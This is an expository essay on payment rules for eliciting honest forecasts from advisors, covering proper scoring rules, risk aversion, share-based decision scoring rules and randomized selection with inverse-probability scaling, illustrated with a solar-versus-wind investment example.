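# The risk that manipulation-proof payment rules place on honest advisors

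## What an honest advisor can lose

People choosing between options often pay an advisor to forecast how each would turn out. A company asks an analyst which plant to build, or a health ministry asks an epidemiologist what would happen with and without distancing rules. The decision maker, or principal, can announce beforehand how the advisor's pay will depend on the advice and on later events, and the advisor will report with those terms in mind. Since the 1950s, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have looked for payment rules that are manipulation-proof, meaning that no false report raises the advisor's expected pay. But expected pay is an average over all possible outcomes, and the advisor receives only one payment. Under most of these rules, what she earns for an honest forecast depends partly on chance. If she dislikes that risk, she may tone the forecast down, ask for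 more money or turn the work away.

### Paying for accuracy

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that can invest in solar or wind energy and asks an expert how likely each is to make a profit. A simpler case is a forecast that has no effect on the event, such as the chance of sun tomorrow. The advisor reports a probability r, the outcome x is 1 (sun) or 0 (cloud), and the principal pays S(r, x). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule proper if an advisor with true belief q maximises her expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. As Chen and colleagues point out, a flat fee of $5 is proper, but it gives her no reason to be accurate.

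The two best-known strictly proper rules are the quadratic or Brier score, which deducts the squared error (r − x)², and the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to the actual outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = q, so the honest report is the unique best one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgement Open evaluates its participants with the Brier score, while Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. A principal can multiply either score by a positive number or add a constant to get reasonable payments. Neither change affects the best report of a risk-neutral advisor, one who cares only about expected pay.

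### When the forecast selects the option

The energy company will build only one plant and never learn whether the other would have made a profit, so it can score only the forecast for the plant it builds. Suppose it promises to build whichever plant has the higher reported chance of profit and to pay the advisor the logarithmic score on that forecast. Let solar's true chance be 0.5 and wind's 0.25, numbers from an example in Othman and Sandholm (2010) that Hudson (2024) restates in *Joint Scoring Rules*. If the advisor reports both truthfully, the company builds solar and her expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If she reports 0.2 for solar and the true 0.25 for wind, the company builds wind, which halves its chance of profit, but her expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about −0.56. The lie about solar doesn't lower her score because solar is never built, and she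 expects a better score on wind because its outcome is less uncertain.

Switching to the Brier score, the other familiar rule, does not help. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) rework the example with this rule, and honesty scores −0.25 against about −0.19 for the lie. Rules of this kind pay an honest forecaster more, on average, when the outcome is easier to predict, and an even chance is the hardest case. They also give a traffic example. A forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible one there, which sends drivers to Route B, where jams are easier to predict. She then scores well on B, and no traffic remains on A to prove her wrong.

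The temptation also arises when several people forecast in turn. In a decision market, traders revise a shared forecast, and each is paid only for how much she improves it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market starts at a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company switches to wind and she earns nothing, because she left the wind forecast unchanged. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless, the company builds solar and she expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic rule.

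Othman and Sandholm proved that, under certain conditions, no scoring rule removes the problem. Their result, as Hudson states it, concerns a single advisor and a principal who always takes the option with the most attractive forecast. It also requires the scoring rule to be symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the outcome labels are swapped, so a correctly predicted loss earns as much as a correctly predicted profit. Under those conditions, no rule can give the advisor a strict incentive to be truthful about the chosen option while leaving her no incentive to lie about the others. Symmetry matters because it spares the principal from having to value every possible outcome, which is the hardest part of many decisions.

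Boeken and colleagues have since proved a broader impossibility result. If the rule must work for every way forecasts might determine the choice, an ordinary scoring rule can fail even for the option the principal tries. They also find that honest rules exist when the principal maximises a known utility and pays in line with it, or when she observes enough repeated outcomes to estimate the forecast's error.

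In all these examples, the advisor has no stake in solar or wind beyond her fee, but paying her for accuracy still tempts her to mislead. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) covers experts with a direct interest in the decision, who have a further reason to mislead.

### The price of the gamble

When there is only one project and it goes ahead whatever the advisor says, she cannot steer the decision. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), the principal pays her 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the probability of success she reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If she believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it honestly, she receives 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she receives 75 either way. A risk-neutral advisor tells the truth for the extra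 6.25, but a risk-averse advisor, who prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, may report 0.5 to get the certain 75.

To say how averse she must be, Liu and Saona use exponential utility, u(z) = −e^(−θz), where z is money and θ > 0 is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a risky payment Z is the certain sum that she values exactly as much:

CE(Z) = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θZ)]

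As θ approaches zero this approaches the average payment, and as θ grows it sinks towards the worst one. Adding a fixed sum to every payment raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that sum, so the advisor's existing wealth has no influence on her choices. That is convenient, if not very lifelike. Setting the certainty equivalent of the truthful report equal to 75 gives

0.75 e^(−18.75θ) + 0.25 e^(31.25θ) = 1,

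which holds at θ ≈ 0.023 per unit of pay. Beyond that point the advisor would rather profess complete ignorance than state what she believes.

The coefficient grows in proportion to the unit of money, as Liu and Saona note, so judging whether 0.023 is large requires multiplying it by the top payment, which gives about 2.3 here. Someone with a coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar would give up roughly $50 to avoid a coin toss for $1,000 either way. She would reach the threshold only once the top payment was about $23,000. By this calculation, small fees should produce nearly honest reports, although *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) cites experiments in which people were markedly risk-averse even over small gambles.

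Misreporting begins well below the line. For an event with two outcomes, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that any risk-averse maximiser of expected utility who faces a smooth, symmetric, strictly proper rule will report a number strictly between her belief and 0.5, unless her belief is 0.5 or a certainty. The more risk-averse she is, the closer she goes to the middle. The reason is visible in the quadratic example. Moving the report a distance d from the truth costs 100d² in average pay, which is next to nothing for small d, while the gap between the good and the bad payment starts to narrow at once. Her best report solves r/(1 − r) = 3e^(−100θ(2r − 1)), with these results:

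| θ per unit of pay | Certainty equivalent of reporting 0.75 | Best report | Certainty equivalent of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.25 | 0.75 | 81.25 |
| 0.01 | 78.72 | 0.68 | 79.47 |
| 0.023 | 74.99 | 0.63 | 78.22 |
| 0.05 | 67.07 | 0.58 | 77.02 |

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that under logarithmic pay of a + b ln r, an advisor with belief p and exponential utility with risk aversion θ reports 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + θb))). The stake b appears only as a multiple of θ, so reducing it brings the report closer to p, but it also reduces the reward for finding the truth. For an advisor with constant relative risk aversion, their results imply that scaling the pay up or down has no effect on the report.

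Risk aversion does not eliminate the incentive to steer. In the solar and wind example, the honest report earns a certain 75 under the quadratic rule. Steering to wind and then reporting its true 0.25 yields 93.75 or 43.75, the same gamble as before, and an advisor with θ above 0.023 would decline it. But an advisor can steer and also shade her report on wind. Reporting 0.2 for solar and 0.32 for wind is worth 79.47 to an advisor with θ = 0.01. At every finite degree of risk aversion, the best shaded report on wind is worth more than the certain 75.

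### Bearing the risk, bending the report, staying away

Risk can do harm in three ways, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

Suppose first that the advisor reports 0.75 even at a loss to herself, out of conscience or concern for her reputation. She loses the risk premium, the average payment minus its certainty equivalent, which at θ = 0.01 is 81.25 − 78.72 = 2.53. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013, reprinted from 1964) is a classic treatment of the concept. For small risks, the premium is roughly half of θ times the variance of the payment, which gives 2.34 here. Nobody else receives what she loses. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) wrote the total surplus from such a contract as the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost minus the cost of risk. A fixed wage would eliminate the cost of risk, and Holmström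 recommends one where the principal can verify what the agent chose, but a principal cannot verify a belief.

If the advisor shades her report instead, the principal bears part of the harm. By reporting 0.68, she gives up 0.52 in average pay and gains 0.75 in certainty equivalent, but the company receives a lower probability than the 0.75 she believes. The effect depends on how the company uses the number. If it only ranks projects that can succeed or fail, and she shades them all by the same formula, the ranking stays correct, because the shaded report still rises with her belief. If the project needs a 0.7 chance of success to break even, the company wrongly drops it. With three or more outcomes, even the ranking can be wrong. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that a firm that treats such reports as the forecaster's true beliefs may go ahead when she is less optimistic and hold back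 when she is more so. The reports also don't all move towards an equal split. In one of their examples, a belief of 0.30 in one of three outcomes becomes a report of about 0.35, which is past the equal share of one third.

The advisor can also decline to take part. Under what economists call a participation constraint, an honest advisor must be at least as well off taking part as staying out. If the work costs her c and her alternative is worth w, her average pay has to cover w + c plus the risk premium. Suppose she already has her forecast and could earn a certain 80 elsewhere in the same hours. A risk-neutral advisor accepts the quadratic contract, which is worth 81.25 to her. An advisor with θ = 0.01 refuses it, because it is worth only 78.72 to her if she plans to be truthful and 79.47 if she plans to shade her forecast. If the company adds 1 to every payment, these values rise to 79.72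 and 80.47, so the advisor who shades accepts and the truthful one still refuses.

Costly research tightens the constraint, because a proper rule can make honest reporting optimal and still pay too little to cover the research. Risk aversion does not always make this worse. Liu and Saona consider a forecaster who starts at even odds and can buy an assessment that will move her belief to 3/4 or 1/4. The rule pays 1 if the outcome she calls more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral forecaster would spend up to 0.25 on the assessment. One with risk aversion θ = ln 2, about 0.69, would spend up to 0.263, because the information also makes her gamble safer. The maximum falls at higher levels of risk aversion and approaches zero in the limit.

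A further condition, limited liability, requires that the advisor never have to pay money in. The quadratic contract meets it, with payments between 0 and 100, but someone who knows nothing can report 0.5 and collect 75, so only 6.25 of the honest expert's average pay rewards what she knows. The company could deduct 75 from every payment. With exponential utility, the deduction would leave the best report unchanged, and someone who knows nothing would earn nothing by reporting 0.5. The truthful expert would then either gain 18.75 or lose 31.25, and if her θ exceeded 0.023, she would value the job at less than zero. The logarithmic rule has no minimum payment, since a report of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

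### Rival ways to pay

Most proposals for paying honest advisors drop one of the assumptions that cause these difficulties. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) abandon symmetry and give the advisor a share in what the chosen option yields, so that she gains by recommending the best one. Chen and colleagues have the principal choose partly at random, so that every option might be tested, and increase the advisor's possible gains and losses on options the principal rarely picks. Hudson pays each of two or more advisors for being more accurate than the rest, so that an easy question gives no advisor an advantage. Liu and Saona keep the single advisor but adjust the payments to her attitude to risk, while others would pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize. Where no outcome will ever show who was right, Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, rewards answers that turn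 out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

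## The case for giving the advisor a share in the chosen option

Suppose the energy company gives its advisor 1% of the profit from whichever plant it builds. She then earns most, on average, when it builds the plant with the highest expected profit, so a lie that leads it to build the other plant costs her money on average too. Her pay doesn't depend on how the rejected plant would have performed, so the company never has to build a worse plant to test a forecast. The incentive can work even if she is risk-averse. If solar and wind would earn the same profit when they succeed and the same loss when they fail, but solar is more likely to succeed, any advisor who prefers more money to less will recommend solar. Both plants offer her the same two possible payments, and solar gives her better odds of the larger one.

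In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked which other payment rules have this advantage. In their model, an advisor recommends an option and forecasts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, sees what happens and pays according to the forecast and the outcome. They proved that every rule that is manipulation-proof for a risk-neutral advisor amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the principal's project. Each share pays a fixed sum for every unit of value the principal obtains.

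### Why only the expected value can earn a reward

A company might want a recommendation and a full forecast that includes the chance of a heavy loss. But if it pays for the forecast based on an ordinary accuracy score, the advisor can again profit by recommending an option that is easy to predict, as she did with wind.

Adjusting the score doesn't help. Compare an option that yields $5 million for certain with one that yields $0 or $10 million on a coin toss. A company that cares only about average profit values them equally. If an honest forecast of the certain option earned the advisor slightly more, she would still prefer that option when its yield was slightly below $5 million, and the company would get the worse of the two. Honest forecasts of both must therefore earn the same on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a manipulation-proof rule can reward the advisor only for getting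 the recommended option's expected value right. It can give her no strict incentive to be truthful about the variance of the results or the probability of any one outcome. They allow one addition, a Brier score for forecasting any evidence the principal will see privately before choosing, because the advisor's recommendation doesn't affect that evidence.

The same pair of options also shows how pay must vary with results. An advisor who reports an expected value of $5 million must receive the same average pay whether the truth is the certain $5 million or the coin toss, so the payment after $5 million must be exactly halfway between the payments after $0 and $10 million. Other gambles with the same average give the same condition at other points, and only a straight line satisfies them all. Pay must therefore be affine in the principal's utility, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of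 it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, show what goes wrong with a curve, using pay proportional to exp(u), where u is the principal's utility. A certain utility of 1 would pay the advisor 2.72, while an even chance of 0 or 1.8 would pay her 3.52 on average, even though it is worth only 0.9 to the principal.

### Selling shares at rising prices

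A plain gift of shares reveals which option the advisor thinks best but not how good she thinks it is. To find out, the principal can sell her shares at a price that rises with each purchase. Let one share pay 1 for each unit of value, and let the price of the next sliver of a share equal the number of shares she already holds. She buys until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth. An advisor who expects a value of m therefore buys m shares, at a total cost of m²/2. If the result is y, she receives

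s = my − m²/2.

When the advisor's true expectation is μ, reporting m earns her mμ − m²/2 on average. This is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. As long as expected values are positive, μ²/2 rises with μ, so she also wants the principal to take the option with the highest μ. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every manipulation-proof rule works this way, although the principal may choose a different price schedule, as long as it is the same for every option and the price never falls as the advisor buys more.

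Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under this rule, an advisor who believes the chance of success is 0.6, and reports it, receives 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 after a success and −0.18 after a failure. Her average pay is 0.18, but she loses money 40% of the time even though her advice is honest and accurate. In the earlier example, where solar had an even chance and wind a 0.25 chance, recommending solar now earns 0.125 on average and steering to wind earns 0.031. For projects of this kind, the rule is equivalent to half of y − (y − m)², which is a bonus for success minus the Brier penalty. The bonus is just large enough to cancel the advisor's incentive to favor options that are easy to predict.

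Rising prices have the side effect of rewarding irrelevant research. Suppose research would show whether solar's chance of success is 0.4 or 0.8, and solar is the better plant either way. The research cannot change the decision, yet it raises the advisor's average pay from 0.18 to 0.20. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, plain shares are the only pay that secures an honest recommendation without ever making an advisor prefer irrelevant research to relevant research. A company that also wants a forecast has to accept some incentive for irrelevant research.

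### No profit from failure

The number of shares can never be negative. If the formula above applied to negative reports, an advisor could recommend a project with an expected loss of 4, report −4 and earn 8 on average, while a project with an expected gain of 3 would earn her only 4.5. She would therefore earn the most by finding the company a project with a very large expected loss and betting against it.

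This separates shares from ordinary markets, where a trader who thinks a project is overvalued can sell it short. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the ban to groups of experts, in cases where the other experts' reports never rule out any belief an expert might hold about the options. Two findings that imply the same expected value must then earn the same, even if one overturns the decision and the other changes nothing. So a principal can't pay each expert for how far a report changes her mind, as prediction markets do, even though she would like to. An expert whose information turns out to be useless can still expect to make money. The only remedy they see is to set each expert's pay by how valuable the information is expected to be before anyone has seen it.

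Shares also cannot reward an advisor for warning the company off a bad project, beyond what she earns on the better one. A principal has more freedom if it can later see how declined projects turned out. In *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025), a private equity firm can observe the returns on deals it passed up, so it can pay its analysts for prudent refusals as well as successful investments.

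### What a cautious shareholder recommends

When every option has the same two possible results, success or failure, risk aversion distorts the advisor's forecast but not her recommendation. Under the payment rule my − m²/2, she can always secure a certain zero by reporting zero, so she shades her report downwards. With exponential utility and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 per unit of pay, a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of about 0.48. Under the symmetric scores, she would instead shade her report towards 0.5, whether her belief was above or below it.

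The recommendation itself suffers once some options are riskier than others. Let the result be normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, and let a be the advisor's coefficient of absolute risk aversion (θ in the earlier formulas). With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of a normally distributed payment is its mean minus a/2 times its variance. An advisor who buys q shares therefore values her position at

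qμ − q²/2 − aq²v/2.

The advisor buys q = μ/(1 + av) shares, which is less than the honest number μ whenever the option is risky. Her position is then worth μ²/(2(1 + av)) to her, so she ranks options by μ²/(1 + av), while the company ranks them by μ.

Suppose, as a plausible example, that results are measured in millions of dollars and pay in thousands, so that one share pays $1,000 for each $1 million of profit. The advisor's risk aversion is a = 0.1 per thousand dollars, as in the earlier $1,000 coin toss. One option has an average profit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $2 million, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 4. The other yields a certain $9 million.

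| What she recommends and reports | Shares bought | Average pay | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option, honest report of 10 | 10 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Risky option, best shaded report | 7.14 | $45,918 | $35,714 |
| Certain option, honest report of 9 | 9 | $40,500 | $40,500 |

She recommends the certain option because 9² is 81, which is more than 100/1.4, or about 71. She would prefer any certain profit above $8.45 million to the risky option. The rule is manipulation-proof only for risk-neutral advisors. The company loses $1 million in average profit because its advisor wants to avoid risk on a fee of about $50,000. Her forecast for the certain option is accurate, so nothing that happens later will expose the mistake.

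She might also refuse the work. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the expert must accept the principal's offer, so their theorems do not cover whether an honest expert would choose to accept it. Here the contract is worth μ²(1 − av)/2 to her if she reports honestly, which is negative when av exceeds 1. With a = 0.1, that happens once the standard deviation passes about $3.2 million. An advisor who plans to shade her report always values the contract above zero. If all the available projects are risky, the offer can therefore drive away an honest advisor while still attracting one who would shade her report.

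A shareholder who dislikes risk would normally hedge, for instance by betting against the project elsewhere, and every such bet undoes part of the incentive. If she offsets her whole stake, she has in effect a fixed wage and no reason to recommend well, and if she goes further, she profits from failure. Hedging only part of the risk can distort her choice in another way. *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value* (Acharya and Bisin, 2009) considers managers who can trade away economy-wide risk but not risk specific to their firm. Such managers pass up firm-specific projects in favour of standard ones with more economy-wide risk. Suppose the advisor can choose between the risky option above, with all its risk specific to the project, and one with a mean of 9 and a variance of 9, with all its risk economy-wide. Without hedging, she scores them at about 71 and 43. If she can hedge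 economy-wide risk at no cost, the second option rises to 81 and she recommends it, although it has a lower average profit and more risk. The company could itself remove economy-wide risk from her pay by subtracting a benchmark from the result, but the project's own risk would remain.

### Smaller shares and fixed fees

The company could shrink the advisor's payments. If it multiplies every payment by k, she reports μ/(1 + akv) and ranks options by μ²/(1 + akv). In the example, she recommends the risky option once k is below about 0.59. With k = 0.5 she makes the right recommendation but still reports $8.33 million when she believes $10 million, and with k = 0.1 she reports $9.62 million. As k approaches zero, both errors vanish. Shrinking the payments is a good solution if the advisor already has her information and has no other interest in the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that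 models with these assumptions would allow paying experts a trillionth of the profit.

Shrinking the shares fails when the advisor has to find the information. Suppose she knows of the certain option, and research would reveal the risky one. On full-sized shares, a risk-neutral advisor would spend up to $9,500 on the research. An advisor with a = 0.1 would spend nothing, because she would not recommend the risky option even if she found it. Smaller shares reduce her fear of the risky option, but also her reward for finding it. She would spend at most $1,250, when k is about 0.28, and about $760 when k = 0.1. No choice of k would make her spend $2,000 to bring the company an extra $1 million. Cadsby, Song and Zubanov (2017), in *The “Sales Agent” Problem*, find a similar pattern in a model and an experiment, with risk-averse people working less under linear pay when the risk multiplies with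 effort.

A company can safely offer less only if it knows the research is cheap. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* finds that a decision maker needs to know a lot about an expert's costs to set incentives of the right size, and takes this as an argument for keeping experts in-house.

The company could instead leave the shares at full size and pay a fixed fee equal to the risk premium. For an honest report on the risky option, the premium is $20,000, which is small beside a $10 million project. The fee would make an honest advisor willing to take part again. But if she receives it whatever she recommends, it raises the value of both options by $20,000, and she still chooses the certain one.

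The company can change her recommendation only by tying the fee to the risk. Paying an extra avm²/2 on each report would exactly cover the risk premium, and she would then report honestly and rank the options correctly. But the company would need to know both a and v, and it cannot safely ask her for the variance because she would gain by exaggerating it. A mistake about a is also expensive. If a risk-neutral advisor received the extra payment designed for a = 0.1, she would recommend a risky option with a mean of $7 million over the certain $9 million.

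Fixed fees work better when the payer already knows what it wants done. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that offered an artist a royalty. They settled on an attractive fixed fee instead, leaving the marketing risk with the company, which was better able to bear it. A fixed fee would not work as well for the energy company, because it is paying to learn which plant to build.

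### The worst-case argument for a plain share

Some economists defend linear pay by arguing that principals know very little. In a theorem published in 2015 and restated in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Carroll showed that a linear contract is best for a principal who knows only some of the actions open to an agent and judges each contract by its worst case. If the agent keeps a fraction α of the output, the principal receives (1 − α)/α times as much as the agent does, so any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a related result for a principal who knows the average reward from each action but not the full distribution. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reaches the same conclusion for agents who divide their effort among several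 tasks.

For advice, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the contract with the least worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the principal gets and what she could have had if she controlled the research and knew its cost. With one advisor, the best contract gives the advisor half the profit. Suppose good advice is worth V to the principal and the advisor keeps a fraction α. If the research is free, the principal gives up αV unnecessarily. If it costs slightly more than αV, the advisor doesn't do it, and the principal misses a gain of almost (1 − α)V. The larger of these losses is smallest at α = 1/2. With n advisors, each receives 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and regret can reach n/(n + 1) of V. No other contract has a smaller worst-case regret, including contracts that also require forecasts.

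This is a strong argument against tiny shares, but larger shares make the problem of risk worse. Carroll's theorem assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, and the advisors in the minimum-regret model maximise expected pay. A risk-averse advisor with a plain share α ranks options by μ − aαv/2. For example, if a = 0.0001 per dollar and she has a half share in a project with an average profit of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, she values her stake at $45,000, the same as half of a certain $90,000. If the project and its standard deviation are both ten times as large, her risk premium is a hundred times as large, and her half of an expected $1 million is worth nothing to her. A principal who knows only the average results cannot predict this, because the premium depends on the variance. Using more advisors spreads the risk but leaves the principal with a smaller fraction of the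 profit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge two further limits. After doing the research, an advisor may conclude that every option will lose money and want to withdraw. And if she has limited liability, she cannot pay her share of a loss. Neither limit matters when the principal can always decline every project and get zero, though a chosen project with a good expected profit can still lose money.

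### When the advisor must pay to learn

Economists have studied the combination of hidden research and risky decisions since the 1980s, under the name of delegated expertise. In an early model, from Lambert's *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects* (1986), an executive has to exert effort to learn how profitable the projects are and then choose one. Lambert shows that the executive and the principal will not always agree on which project is best, and that the firm may invest too little or too much in risky projects. *Principal and expert agent* (2004) shows that distorting decisions can reduce the risk that a risk-averse agent bears, so a principal may deliberately accept some bad choices.

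The cost falls when the principal has better information. Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú (2010), in *Executive Pay with Observable Decisions*, study a risk-averse chief executive who chooses between two options, each of which can succeed or fail. Because shareholders know the odds before any research, they can provide the same incentives more cheaply by tying pay to the decision as well as the result, which exposes the executive to less risk. If research reveals much more about one option than the other, the best contract pays a flat amount for choosing the one that remains more uncertain, and the incentive comes entirely from varying pay with the result of the other. For example, if research can reveal nothing about wind and everyone puts its chance of success at one half, a risk-neutral advisor could receive 50 for recommending wind, and 100 or 0 for recommending solar, depending on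 whether solar succeeds. She recommends solar only if she thinks its chance is above one half, and she bears no risk when she chooses wind. For a risk-averse advisor, the company would raise the solar payments. The share-selling rules, by contrast, have to set the same prices for every option because their principal knows nothing about any of them.

These models also have sources of error other than caution. Zambrano (2013) finds in *Motivating Informed Decisions* that the principal should tilt the choice towards the risky project when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Gervais, Heaton and Odean argue in *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting* that overconfidence offsets some of a risk-averse manager's caution, so firms can persuade him more cheaply to pursue valuable risky projects. However, a company that relies on overconfidence gets bolder decisions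 from someone who judges the odds less accurately.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, show how much of the loss would remain under any contract. Their principal has an easier task than the energy company, because she eventually learns the truth whatever she decides and can base payments on it. The agent can do any research he likes, at a cost, and nobody can verify what he finds. If he is risk-neutral and can lose money, the principal can get any research she wants, honestly reported, for no more than it costs him plus what he could earn elsewhere. This remains true even if he can leave after seeing the results. Selling him the whole project generally fails in that case, because he can do different research and leave if the results are bad.

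If the advisor is risk-averse, the principal has to pay more than the cost of the research to get any. She has to pay him more when he is right than when he is wrong to make learning worthwhile, and he can still be wrong unless the research makes him certain. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and $1,000 of research raises the chance of a correct answer from 1/2 to 3/4. A risk-neutral advisor will do the work if he receives $2,000 when right and pays $2,000 when wrong, an average payment to him of exactly $1,000. If he instead has exponential utility with a = 0.0001 per dollar, under the cheapest contract he receives about $2,111 when right and pays $1,742 when wrong, an average of $1,148. The extra $148 the principal pays only compensates him for risk. If the advisor can also quit after doing the research, Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the best contract generally leaves him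 better off than if he had turned it down, because the principal may find it cheaper to overpay him a little than to make him bear more risk.

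## The case for choosing partly at random and scaling up the pay

A share in the chosen option rewards an advisor only for getting that option's expected value right. Some principals want more, such as a full forecast for every option, or a market that pays each trader for what she adds. But nobody can check a forecast for a plant the company never builds. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) and later *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) address this problem by having the company occasionally build the less promising plant.

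The company announces the procedure in advance. After hearing the forecasts, it assigns every option some chance of selection, usually giving the favourite most of the probability. It then draws one option at random, scores the forecast for that option under any strictly proper rule, and divides the score by the option's chance of selection. So if it draws a plant that had a 10% chance, it multiplies the score for that plant's forecast by ten.

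### Why the chances cancel

Let f_a be the chance of option a, and let S_a(r_a) be the average score the advisor expects for a forecast r_a if the company builds a. Her average pay is

Σ f_a × S_a(r_a)/f_a = Σ S_a(r_a).

The chances cancel out, so on average she earns what she would if the company built every plant and scored every forecast in full. She gains nothing by shifting the draw, and her average pay for each forecast is highest when she reports her true belief. Under the quadratic rule 100[1 − (r − x)²], with the usual beliefs of 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind, honest forecasts earn 75 + 81.25 = 156.25 on average, whichever plant the company favours. Reporting 0.2 for solar, the lie that used to pay, now lowers her average pay by 9.

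Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can make honesty strictly best without the randomness, which extends the earlier impossibility result beyond principals who always take the favourite. Suppose wind has no chance of being chosen, and two advisors agree about solar but disagree about wind. Any given report earns both of them the same on average, because wind's result never affects the payment. The advisor whose honest report earns less can therefore copy the other's report and lose nothing, and if the two reports earn the same, either advisor can do so.

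The scaling is also necessary, at least for rules that vary smoothly with the forecast. A trader in a market doesn't know the final chances, because later traders may change them. If an honest forecast earned her more at some final chances than at others, she would have a reason to push the market towards those. Her average pay must therefore be the same at all of them, and Chen and colleagues show that this requires a payment inversely proportional to the chance. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) still describes combining random choice with inverse scaling as the way to restore honest reports when forecasts drive a decision.

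With a single advisor, the scaling can be hard to notice. In one of Chen and Kash's rules, the principal picks each option with a chance proportional to its reported probability of success. The advisor receives 2Σr − Σr² after a success and −Σr² after a failure, summing over all her forecasts. For solar and wind, she receives 1.19 after a success or −0.31 after a failure. Neither payment includes a large multiplier, because an option gets a small chance only when its forecast is low. But the company builds wind a third of the time, which lowers its overall chance of success from 0.5 to 0.42.

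The same rule fails in a market. Chen and Kash consider a trader who agrees with the market's current forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7. She does best by changing both to 0.75. This leaves Σr unchanged and lowers Σr² from 1.13 to 1.125, so she earns a guaranteed 0.005 for erasing the information the principal needs. Dividing the pay by each option's final chance of being chosen, as in the later design, removes this incentive for traders who care only about average pay.

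### What the draw costs the advisor

The chances cancel from the average but not from the risk. Suppose for a moment that the advisor knows exactly what each forecast will score, so that only the draw is uncertain. If option a scores s_a, she receives s_a/f_a with probability f_a. The average of the squared payment is Σ f_a(s_a/f_a)², and subtracting the square of the average leaves

variance = Σ s_a²/f_a − (Σ s_a)².

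Suppose solar and wind both score 1 and are chosen with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The advisor receives 1.01 if solar is chosen and 100 if wind is. Her average pay is 2, and the variance is 1.01 + 100 − 4, or about 97. With exponential utility and θ = 0.1 per unit of pay, her certainty equivalent is only 1.11, so she places almost no value on the wind payment. A 1% chance of a prize of any size is worth at most −ln(0.99)/θ, or about 0.10, to her.

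With even chances, both payments are 2, so the variance is zero. More generally, the draw carries no risk when the scores are positive and the chances are proportional to them. For example, scores of 3 and 1 with chances of 3/4 and 1/4 pay 4 either way. But the company wants the chances to depend on which plant is better, with the better plant's chance as close to 1 as possible. The table also shows how much profit the company gives up, on average, if solar's expected profit is $1 million higher than wind's.

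| Chance of solar / wind | Pay if solar / wind comes up | Variance | Certainty equivalent at θ = 0.1 | Average profit the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 / 2 | 0 | 2.00 | $500,000 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.11 / 10 | 7.1 | 1.72 | $100,000 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.01 / 100 | 97 | 1.11 | $10,000 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 1.001 / 1,000 | 997 | 1.01 | $1,000 |

The company could make up the difference with a fixed fee. As long as scores are never negative, the fee has a ceiling, because the most she can lose to risk here is the value of the wind score. At a 1% chance, the fee would be 0.89, which is small if the fees are small compared with what is at stake in the decision.

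Negative scores remove the ceiling, because the division scales up losses too. If solar scores 1 and wind scores −1, the average is zero and the variance is 101, hardly more than before. But the advisor now has a 1% chance of owing 100, and her certainty equivalent is −54.

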